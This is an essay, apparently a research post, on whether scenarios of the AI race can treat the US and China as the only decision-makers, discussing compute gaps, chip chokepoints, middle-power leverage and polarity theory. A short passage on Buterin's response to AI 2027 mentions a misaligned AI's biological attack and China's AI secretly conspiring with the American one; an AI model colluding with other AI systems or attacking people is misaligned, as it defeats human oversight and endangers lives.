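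Dependent countries may also be hard to predict. Leicht argues that many mid-sized states don't understand how much they will need AI, so they may turn down deals that would serve them well. They could then accept Chinese infrastructure on ruinous terms once the need becomes obvious, try to slow down AI progress, or see their welfare systems fail as jobs disappear. Any of these could cause trouble for the leading powers, and a model that includes only those powers would miss it.

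### What a model can leave out

It is reasonable for a two-power model to leave out a third state's decisions if they always follow from those of the United States and China. Suppose the outcome is *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the choices of the United States, China and the third state. If *c* = *g*(*a*, *b*), then the outcome is *f*(*a*, *b*, *g*(*a*, *b*)), which depends only on *a* and *b*. The third state may still suffer greatly in the scenario, but a writer who knows what the United States and China do can work out the rest, and gains nothing by treating the third state as a separate decision-maker.

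This is a stronger defence than saying that other countries are unimportant, but it fails if a government could reasonably respond to the same pressure in two ways that lead to different endings. In that case, *a* and *b* no longer determine *c*, so *g* does not exist. The defence also fails if the third state acts first and the leaders have to respond.

Europe 2031 provides a rough test by estimating what would happen if Europe made a different choice. In its alternative future, an ambitious Europe raises its share of world compute to 15 per cent by 2031. Most of the increase comes from the United States' share, which falls by about nine percentage points, to roughly 60 per cent. Total world compute stays about the same because chip suppliers are already producing at close to full capacity, so Europe would only change where the chips go.

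A supporter of the two-power position would point out that the United States still has four times as much compute as Europe after Europe's best effort. But China's share falls slightly in this future, to about 13.5 per cent, so Europe would have more compute than China. If compute decided which states to include, a writer would have to add Europe or drop China. Most two-power writers would do neither, because they expect China to act as a single power and Europe not to. They may be right, but that is a claim about political institutions and needs its own evidence.

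### Two poles or one and a half

The case for including China in a two-power scenario is weaker than it looks, because on several measures China is much closer to the countries left out than to the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) offers a vivid comparison, based on satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres. It counts and measures the cooling units at Horinger to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use, then uses Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

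Horinger's operating buildings appear to contain about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, the usual standard of comparison for AI chips, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or from about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

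Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the world's 60 or so largest. The national figures are also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

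Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and eight times the capacity of Horinger. However, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI judges that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

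Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Stanford found in the 2026 AI Index that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) puts the two sides at parity in models. Brookings still sees a clear American lead, with China's best models trailing by several months or more.

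The table shows the gap in models alongside the gaps in resources, using two further estimates. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares how much compute the two companies produce, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind.

| Measure | American lead over China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute produced in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 times | Somala and Bye |
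| Private AI investment in 2025 | About 23 times | Shimabukuro |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | About 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| AI revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic against six leading Chinese firms | About 10 times | Epoch AI |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | About 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Performance of the best model | 2.7 per cent | Washington Examiner |

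The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because a small difference in test scores can correspond to a large difference in ability, especially when both models score near the maximum. Still, Chinese developers clearly get much more out of their compute than its quantity would suggest.

One explanation is that training a model uses only part of a country's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have more effect on a whole AI ecosystem than on any single training run. A company with limited chips can still train one excellent model, but it may struggle to serve that model to hundreds of millions of users or run enough experiments for the next one.

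AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that American compute is divided among competitors. When the group wrote *AI 2027*, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. The group put China only three to six months behind because it expected the Chinese government to pool two-thirds of the country's 15 per cent share in one project. With Epoch's newer figure of about 10 per cent, the same fraction would give the project just under 7 per cent of the world's compute. It could still compete with a company as large as OpenAI was when the group wrote *AI 2027*, but not with one that had absorbed its American rivals.

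A writer who leaves out Europe because AI moves too fast for latecomers has to explain why China can keep up. A six-month lag leaves China a serious competitor while progress is slow, but could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development. In *AI 2027*, China keeps up by stealing an American model and centralising its own AI research. If either failed, the speed argument would exclude China too, leaving only the United States.

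However, there are other reasons to include China. Goujon and colleagues compare it with a group they call the G7+ (the large Western economies, Japan and their partners) on eight layers of the AI industry. China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, while the G7+ dominates semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital services. China also has nuclear weapons and could blockade Taiwan. It could therefore stop an American AI project, or make one much more expensive, without training the best model. This is a good reason to model China's decisions, but it depends more on China's overall power than on its AI.

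The scholarly dispute over the number of poles is about that overall power. Brooks and Wohlforth count only one pole, while the political scientist Jennifer Lind argued in 2024 that China had become a superpower and that the world was bipolar again. Of the three views, Schweller's "unbalanced bipolarity", with two poles of unequal strength, is closest to the "one and a half" that the AI figures suggest.

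Much of this dispute is about how powerful a state must be to count as a pole. The Soviet economy was always far smaller than the American one, but few scholars deny that the Soviet Union was a pole, so a state can evidently qualify without being the leader's equal. By that standard, China probably qualifies on its overall capabilities, but the case based on its AI compute, which is about a seventh of America's, would be much weaker.

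### What would show the two-state model to be wrong

The most direct evidence against the two-power assumption would be a third country whose frontier models stayed within a few months of the leaders. Nothing in Poleg's data suggests this is close to happening. A large increase in compute elsewhere would be more ambiguous. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced data-centre projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, nearly as much as the roughly 30 gigawatts that existed worldwide at the start of 2026. But these data centres would create new decision-makers only if the host governments could use them in ways Washington opposed.

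A third state without frontier AI could also prove the model wrong. This would happen if it refused something Washington or Beijing badly wanted, and that leading power either changed its plans or failed to overcome the refusal in time. However, a defender of the two-power position can always say afterwards that the leading power allowed the refusal. For example, Washington could have said no when the UAE negotiated its way past the diffusion framework. Analysts should therefore specify beforehand what each leading power wants and how long a refusal must last to count.

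Countries in similar positions might also respond differently to the same American or Chinese demand. If two chip suppliers faced equal pressure and only one gave in, with visible effects on who could build advanced AI, then American and Chinese choices did not determine the result. Different responses with trivial effects would weaken the case for a two-country model less.

The two-state model could also be wrong because only one state turns out to be decisive. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. If Chinese models then fell years behind, and Beijing could not or would not use its other kinds of power to slow the United States, a scenario with one decisive government would predict events better than a scenario with two.

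## The case for modelling other states as well

One reason to include other states in a scenario is that the supply of AI chips depends on them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan on Dutch and Japanese machines, and they need fast memory that comes largely from South Korea. Huawei relies on some of the same countries. Each of these steps is a *chokepoint*, meaning few firms can perform it and others cannot quickly replace them. If the governments that host those firms can decide how much the United States and China each get, a model of only those two countries omits part of what determines the outcome.

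### Who could withhold what

ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips on silicon wafers. The website Live in the Future, citing Reuters, reports that ASML produced 48 EUV machines in 2025 and plans to produce 60 in 2026. Factories cut off from new machines could keep using the ones they have, so an embargo would slow the growth of chip production long before it reduced output. After a fire at ASML, Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* described a smaller version of this effect, in which late machines would delay new factories in reaching full capacity.

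China has never had EUV machines. Its factories use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each wafer several times, which costs more and yields fewer working chips. Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips this way, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which reports more than 300 DUV machines running in Chinese plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes engineers from ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron who work full time inside the factories to maintain the tools, and it mentions experts who think the tools would all fail within a year without these engineers.

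Others expect a cut-off to work more slowly. The Washington advocacy group FDD Action (2026), in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281*, supports a ban on servicing but predicts only that Huawei's machines could become obsolete "within a few years". The longer estimate seems safer, because Chinese factories already do some of the work without ASML. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that they buy parts on secondary markets, some from dismantled machines, and hire independent engineers to install them. A cut-off could also hurt the country that asked for it. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that Chinese memory makers rely on ASML too, so American data centres could pay more for memory.

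Taiwan could withhold finished chips, which would hurt the United States much sooner than a halt in ASML's deliveries would. Existing data centres would keep running, but new ones would stand empty once stocks ran out. Taiwan is unlikely to do this deliberately, since it relies on American support against China. TSMC has clearer leverage over ASML. Asia Times argues that TSMC is the only customer able to absorb ASML's newest machines in the volumes that pay for ASML's research, and TSMC has publicly balked at a price of $350 million. A Dutch embargo on Taiwan would therefore do great damage to ASML.

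*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) puts South Korea's share of the world market for memory chips at over 60 per cent. AI processors use fast, stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory and are of little use for AI without them, so a refusal to sell would also hurt buyers as soon as their stocks ran out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall even further behind Nvidia if it cannot get foreign memory.

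Japan could withhold Tokyo Electron's machines and the engineers who maintain them. Japanese companies also supply much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Factories use up photoresist continuously, so losing it would disrupt production sooner than losing access to new machines.

### How far Washington already decides

The United States claims jurisdiction over many of these products under the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) notes that the version for chipmaking tools can even cover a machine because of one part inside it, if American technology went into the plant that made the part.

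In December 2024, the US government extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items and added high-bandwidth memory to its control list, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises. The US therefore partly decides whether South Korea sells this memory to China. A month later, the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks that help companies such as TSMC comply with American law.

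The December rule on tools exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) expected both to announce their own controls in exchange. Washington evidently valued their consent. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in a briefing, "We need our allies on board with our controls", according to Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*.

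The Dutch have only partly gone along with American wishes. In 2019, under heavy pressure from Washington, they blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, and in 2023 they restricted some DUV machines. But Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. McGuire (2025) complained to Congress that neither the Netherlands nor Japan had fully matched American controls, which left advanced Chinese factories with access to tools, components and servicing.

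This partial refusal is the best evidence that third states have already affected the AI contest. The four suppliers, none of which has threatened to cut off the United States, have had to choose whether to join American restrictions on China, and two have joined only partly. If those two had complied fully, Huawei would probably be making fewer AI chips, and the argument for treating China as a second AI power would be weaker.

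A defender of the two-power position can reply that Washington allowed all this and could have forced a change years ago. Congress may soon test that claim. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give supplier countries 150 days to match American controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself, including on foreign-made items with "more than zero percent" American content. The bill accommodates some allied interests. Its countrywide ban on equipment exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, which appears to cover those of Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers.

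The bill was still before Congress in November 2026, when Republicans were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). If the bill passes in this form and ASML's engineers are still servicing advanced Chinese factories well after the 240 days, against American wishes, the two-power model will have failed a fairly clear test. If the Dutch give in before the deadline, the model will look much better.

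### Influence from standing between two rivals

Countries can also have influence without controlling a chokepoint. Tran uses the term *technological swing states* for countries that have real technical capacity and political flexibility but cannot impose rules on everyone else. Such a state has some combination of a strong base of research and skilled people, an important place in a supply chain, control of infrastructure such as data centres or submarine cables, and a say in intergovernmental negotiations over standards. It also keeps working relations with both leading powers, so neither can take its support for granted.

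Tran's more original argument is about trust. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and rival governments have good reasons to keep their models secret. Washington and Beijing therefore cannot easily verify each other's capabilities or promises. Tran argues that authority then moves to whoever runs credible audits and certification, and that a capable third country could do this for both sides. Tran's example of a state that builds influence on audits and standards is Singapore. India's influence comes more from shaping how participants in international meetings define the goals of AI policy.

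South Korea practises *hedging*, keeping ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When American controls in 2022 and 2023 threatened the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, Seoul obtained waivers that let the companies keep importing American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran attributes this to the risk each power ran in pressing Seoul too hard. Washington might push it towards Beijing, and Beijing might push it to adopt American controls faster.

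The waivers gave the companies time to rearrange investments worth billions of dollars, but Washington could end them at any time, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the American diffusion framework as a success, but Washington has since withdrawn that rule. The case shows that a swing state can win delays and exceptions. It is weaker evidence that such a state can change who leads in AI. None of Tran's three cases shows the United States and China relying on a third country to check each other's models.

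Countries can also gain influence by hosting the meetings where rules take shape. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) and NATO. The study found that the documents shared priorities, such as accountability for algorithms and protection of data, but differed in their methods for pursuing them. The researchers had expected a divide along American and Chinese lines. Turbov's best example of lasting influence is a set of AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The principles were non-binding in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline. But agreeing on priorities is easy for governments, and the study does not show that any of these documents changed what an American or Chinese developer did.

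### What cheap models change

Two papers from Chatham House, a British institute of international affairs, consider how other countries might come to depend less on the leading countries. One argues that the AI race may become "multipolar", meaning that the market would have several strong suppliers, not that the world would have several great powers. It accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead in developing the most advanced AI, but it separates that race from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find useful applications, where smaller countries have a better chance.

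Chatham House expects security fears to have the same effect. Governments are spending more on defence, and part of the money goes to local AI companies, much as military contracts once helped to build Silicon Valley. As American AI companies work more closely with the Pentagon, foreign governments have more reason to worry about depending on them. A fall in the valuations of AI companies could speed up the change, because investors might then move from the most expensive models to cheaper ones that are good enough for most purposes. No such fall had happened by 2026. The largest American technology companies spent over $300 billion in 2025 and planned to spend far more after that.

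Open-weight models matter here because a government that has downloaded one can run it on its own computers, and no foreign company can switch it off. Chatham House's other paper, a guide to strategies for middle powers, says that these models make hedging more practical, because a country can adapt several of them to its own languages and laws instead of relying on one supplier. The guide also warns that this takes a lot of expertise, and that a country can gradually become tied to one vendor through data formats and staff training, without ever deciding to.

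A country that downloads a model still depends on the chip supply chain to run it and on a developer being willing to publish the next one. Open models also trail closed ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks, according to a finding Tran cites. That delay may hardly matter to a hospital or a tax office, but at the pace American research reaches by August 2027 in *AI 2027*, five months would contain about ten years of ordinary research. The open-weight argument is therefore strong if AI improves steadily but weak in a fast takeoff, which is when two-power writers think the outcome will be settled.

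### Whether a race is the right picture

One objection to *Europe 2031* is that it treats AI as a race, which ranks competitors on a single axis and so discounts Europe's market, industry and skilled workers. On this view, the race frame also explains why the end of the story presents ASML as something for Washington to seize, when it is the one company both rivals depend on and ought to be Europe's strongest source of leverage. Another reading of the same facts is that Europe has better relations with each leading power than they have with each other, and that both want its customers.

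The objection also shows that the race picture depends on three assumptions. Access to the best model must be so valuable that an economy without it falls apart, and no second-best model can be close enough to prevent this. AI must also not become so powerful that it creates abundance for everyone and makes the competition pointless. All three could hold, but *Europe 2031* builds them into its plot without defending them.

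Still, the race frame only partly explains what happens to ASML. The MATCH Act makes much the same demand of the Netherlands that the scenario places in 2028, and its sponsors are responding to the real importance of ASML's older machines. An asset that both rivals need will attract threats as well as offers. It is less plausible that the Dutch get nothing in return. The Chatham House guide recommends that countries trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models, and a scenario could easily have the Dutch government ask for this.

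Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a related problem in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost unlimited power by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Yet in the same scenario, cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

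Buterin examines the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, fast testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. An engineered pathogen could still kill a great many people, but a misaligned AI might not risk an attack if it expected only partial success.

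Other states matter to this argument because it requires independent defences. Buterin's conditions are that local authorities run their own physical security, that the leading AI can't hack all of them at once, and that it doesn't control what everyone reads and believes. A world with many well-defended countries would meet these conditions more easily than one where everyone depends on a single American system. Buterin therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and considers blanket hostility to open-weight models a growing risk.

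Buterin admits that these arguments are speculative, that they work better if powerful AI arrives later than 2027, and that many security experts are more pessimistic about defence against hacking. Another difficulty is that extra AI systems protect people only if at least some of them are loyal to people. In *AI 2027*, China's AI, the second strongest, secretly conspires with the American one. Even so, most of the world dies in the scenario, and it is a real gap that the plot leaves out the possibility that a third country could have prepared its own defences.

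### Having leverage and being able to use it

Leicht agrees that middle powers have assets but thinks they are wasting them. He attributes this to the "awareness gap" in the essay's title, meaning that these governments underestimate how fast AI is improving. Such a government might eventually restrict ASML's exports as a "desperation move" after falling behind, even though it could have used the company's position as leverage years earlier.

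Leicht doubts that a shock will alert these governments, because their decline is likely to be gradual. Warnings from the industry can also backfire. European policymakers have said that visits from the heads of AI companies left them more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. These governments' limited understanding of AI doesn't necessarily help Washington either, because a country that doesn't know what access to AI is worth won't make large or lasting concessions to get it.

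The Dutch response to the MATCH Act fits this diagnosis quite well. Stanciuc reports that the foreign ministry worries mainly about American law reaching beyond American borders, and that ASML's finance chief warns a ban would make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither is a demand for access to American models or chips. IO+ also reports criticism within the Netherlands that the government has let Washington push it around, while Nvidia was allowed to sell advanced chips to China in exchange for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds.

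But greater awareness would not remove the other obstacles. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+. Under decrees China adopted this year, a foreign company can face severe penalties if it breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML could have to break Chinese law to obey American law. If the Dutch refused Washington, they would face American controls on the parts inside ASML's machines. A Dutch government that fully understood AI could still conclude that using its leverage against either side would do the Netherlands too much harm.

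A scenario writer who adds the Netherlands because of ASML's monopoly also needs to consider whether the Dutch government has the legal power to stop or continue ASML's sales, can bear the retaliation, and can act before the other side finds a substitute. The Dutch could probably meet these conditions for a limited aim, such as delaying a ban on servicing or getting something in return for it, but much less likely for an attempt to halt AI development in the United States.

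## Whether two powers are more stable than many

Countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea can affect who builds advanced AI, but the world is not necessarily safer when more governments have influence. Political scientists have debated a version of this question since 1964, when Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, and Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite.

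Deutsch and Singer defined "stable" somewhat differently from Waltz. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers to more. Their full definition, quoted in the reading notes *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), also requires that no nation becomes dominant and that most members of the system survive. Waltz at first considered both how long a system lasts and how peacefully it adjusts, but *Unrest Assured* points out that he later counted only how long it lasts.

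Whether the Cold War counts as stable depends on the definition of stability. Its two-power system lasted about 45 years, a short time compared with the centuries in which Europe had several great powers. But it looks much more stable when judged by whether the strongest states fought each other directly, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war. Avoiding a large war matters more for AI policy than how long a system lasts, and the statistical studies also measure war.

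### Why two might be safer

Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), briefly argues that two powers are more stable than many. In a two-power world, each power knows who threatens it. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss the war as a quarrel between faraway strangers, as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed the crisis over Czechoslovakia in 1938, because a gain for the Soviet side would look like an American loss. Among several powers, a government can hope that another will deal with the danger, and an aggressor can hope that its opponents will never unite.

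Two dominant powers can also tolerate disloyal allies. In 1956, Britain and France tried to force America to go along with them by sending troops to seize the Suez Canal. America opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It risked little by doing so, because both allies needed its protection much more than it needed their help. Germany could not have treated Austria-Hungary this way in 1914, because without its ally it would have been alone in the middle of Europe.

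Waltz adds that very large states do a smaller share of their business abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union did little business with each other, so they had fewer occasions for dispute.

Waltz concedes that two powers tend to overreact, since each treats any move by the other as a threat. He considers overreaction a lesser evil than the miscalculation he expects among several powers, because at worst it leads to unnecessary arms spending and limited wars. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, but they were limited in the sense that neither became a direct contest for survival between the superpowers, which is the outcome Waltz most wants to avoid.

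Waltz also doubts that having two powers was enough to keep the peace after 1945, and thinks nuclear weapons were much of the reason it lasted. A government can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks it will probably win, but even a small chance of nuclear retaliation may deter it. He thinks the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states is close to zero. If so, the number of great powers matters much less once they all have nuclear weapons, and his earlier argument loses some of its importance.

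### Why several might be safer

Deutsch and Singer's case rests on two mechanisms. One is that states with several partners and rivals often have interests that cut across their disputes. They may need an opponent on one issue as an ally on another, which gives them a reason to limit the dispute. Wayman, whose study of war tests both theories, gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought on opposite sides in Yemen in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel. When there are only two sides, every dispute adds to the hostility between them.

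The other mechanism is divided attention. More powers make more pairs, but each pair gets less attention. If each of *N* powers divides its attention equally among the rest, each of the others receives a share of 1/(*N* − 1):

| Number of powers | Pairs | Average share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| 3 | 3 | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 6 | 33 per cent |
| 5 | 10 | 25 per cent |
| 8 | 28 | 14 per cent |

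Deutsch and Singer reason that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two can slide into an arms race or a war. If the minimum were 30 per cent, the share a state typically gives each rival would exceed it among four powers but not among five.

This argument's weakness is that governments do not divide their attention equally. One of five powers could give 70 per cent of its attention to its main enemy and 10 per cent to each of the other three. The average would still be 25 per cent, but 70 per cent is ample for an arms race. Having more powers therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that rivalries will stay mild.

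Waltz accepts that attention is divided but concludes the opposite, that distracted governments misjudge one another. Both effects could be real, since divided attention might slow an arms race between two states that are already watching each other and also cause them to overlook a third until it is too late.

Deutsch and Singer are less optimistic about a world of many powers than people often assume. The reading notes quote their conclusion that even many-power systems are "self-destroying" in the long run, although tightly divided two-power systems are less stable in both the short and the long run. In the 1960s, they hoped that if states could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a gradual move towards more powers might give them time to find a more dependable basis for order.

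### Reckless allies and absent ones

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) gives the most detailed account of how several powers stumble into war. It begins with a difficulty in Waltz's theory, which predicts that when there are several powers, states will do both too much and too little for their allies.

Among many powers, states can do too much or too little to counter a threat. In *chain-ganging*, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914. In *buck-passing*, each state leaves others to stop an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s. Neither should happen with two powers, because a superpower can survive without its small allies and no other state is strong enough to stop its rival for it.

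Christensen and Snyder argue that the choice depends on whether leaders think the attacker or the defender has the advantage. If leaders expect quick conquests, they think they must help an ally at once or lose it, so they commit unconditionally in advance. If they expect a long stalemate, they can stay out while the others exhaust themselves. European leaders before 1914 remembered short, decisive wars and expected another. In the late 1930s they remembered the trenches and expected a stalemate. Christensen and Snyder judge both expectations almost exactly wrong, since defence had the advantage in 1914 and attack was much easier by the late 1930s.

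France in 1912 shows how far the first expectation could push a government. Austria had mobilised part of its army during a Balkan crisis, and French leaders seem to have wanted a Russian military response more than the Russians did. They feared fighting Germany without Russia more than being dragged by Russia into a Balkan war.

Christensen and Snyder also consider other explanations for the buck-passing of the 1930s. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union can't fully explain it, because republican France had formed a close alliance with the Russian tsar before 1914. The lack of a Soviet border with Germany can't fully explain it either, because Stalin had one after September 1939 and still stayed out of the war. These are good replies, but the theory is built around two wars whose outcomes everyone already knew. It also allows for exceptions in a two-power world, and Christensen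 and Snyder call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea". The superpowers sometimes overcommitted themselves during the Cold War, which Christensen and Snyder attribute more to domestic politics and mistaken beliefs than to the number of powers.

### When one of two powers is falling behind

The political scientist Dale Copeland gives a reason to worry about two-power systems in particular. In his theory, a rising state has no good reason to start a major war, since it will be stronger if it waits. But a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning, especially if its decline looks deep and inevitable.

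The number of powers affects how strong a declining state must be before it risks an attack. With several powers, it may face a coalition, or exhaust itself against one rival while the others stay out, so it is likely to attack only if it has marked military superiority. With two, it has a single opponent to defeat, and Copeland argues that it may attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker.

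Copeland's older examples are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. Each pair went to war when the two sides were essentially equal. He also finds that the superpower that foresaw its own decline started the main crises of the early Cold War. These crises stopped short of war, so they fit both Copeland's claim that decline is dangerous and Waltz's claim that nuclear-armed opponents become careful.

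Scholars disagree even about which cases had two powers and which had several. Copeland counts the war between Athens and Sparta as a failure of a two-power system. Wayman uses the same war to show the dangers of several powers, because neither city felt it could survive without its allies. Athens could not let its friend Corcyra lose its fleet to Corinth, and Sparta could not let its ally Corinth be defeated. The conclusion depends on whether we count the two strongest states or ask whether those states could defend themselves alone.

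There are so few examples that reclassifying one can greatly affect the conclusion. The belief that two powers are safer rests mainly on the Cold War, when the leading states also acquired nuclear weapons. That case alone cannot show how much of the stability came from having two powers and how much came from nuclear weapons.

### What the statistics show

Wayman tried to avoid this problem by treating polarity as a matter of degree. He measured capabilities and alliances roughly every five years and compared each measurement with the amount of war in the following five years. He counted war in nation-months, so two countries at war for ten months count as 20.

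He classed the system as power bipolar when the two strongest states had more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By this rule, it had several poles for 34 per cent of the period. Of the wars between states that involved a major power, 27 per cent occurred in those years, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars. When the system was power bipolar, three-quarters of the wars were small. The result supports Waltz on the size of wars but not on their frequency.

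Wayman's finding is less relevant to the Cold War than it sounds. If power was bipolar for 66 per cent of the study's 150 years, or about 99 years, only about 20 of those years came after the Second World War. Most of the bipolar years therefore fall in a period when Europe had at least five major powers, none of which had nuclear weapons. The relationship also weakens if the dividing lines move.

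For alliances, Wayman's results support Deutsch and Singer, but only in the twentieth century. When the major powers became less tightly grouped into blocs from one five-yearly reading to the next, war tended to decrease, with a correlation of −0.56. In the nineteenth century, looser alliances tended to be followed by more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility may have led governments to leave their blocs and look for other partners, making the loosening a symptom of approaching war, but he had no measure of hostility to test this. The twentieth-century result is also fragile, because it rests on only about 14 observations from 1900 to 1965.

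Earlier researchers had reached different conclusions. Michael Haas's *International Subsystems* (1970) compared groups of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, using statistical methods that sort variables by how closely they vary together. Having several powers fell into the same category as frequent war, but so did having many member states. This makes the finding hard to interpret, because a region with more states has more pairs that could fight. According to Wayman, Haas concluded that two-power systems have "fewer but longer wars", the reverse of Wayman's own result. Wayman suspects that Haas's categories mixed the distribution of power with the pattern of alliances.

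Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose results Wayman also reports, counted clusters of allied states worldwide in the twentieth century and the number of pairs among them. More pairs went with more war over the next five years (a correlation of 0.32), and so did an increase in the number of pairs (0.52). Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 10 and 27 per cent of the variation in the amount of war. Wayman's −0.56 accounts for about 31 per cent, so none of the three correlations accounts for most of the variation.

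Wayman objects that Bueno de Mesquita's method gives every cluster equal weight. In 1960 one of the 11 clusters was just Finland and Mongolia, yet it raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. The objection is strong if the question is what leads great powers to fight. But Wayman left out smaller states, so we can't learn from his study whether they matter. He also compared nine measures of how states group into blocs, including his own, and found that some moved in opposite directions.

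Wars seem to have been larger when power was more evenly spread, and tight blocs were probably dangerous in the twentieth century. Neither result is strong enough to predict how a third AI power would affect the chance of war.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The United States and China are both plausible poles, but their AI rivalry lacks some of the conditions that Waltz thought made two powers safe.

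The most important missing condition is self-reliance. In 1956 the United States could punish Britain and France over Suez because it could manage without their help, but it can't yet build its AI data centres without TSMC. In that respect, its dependence on Taiwan is closer to Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary. Unlike Austria-Hungary, however, Taiwan's government has little interest in provoking a war, and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island. A war over Taiwan could still draw in both leading powers because neither can quickly replace the island's chip production, which is the kind of danger Waltz associated with a world of several powers.

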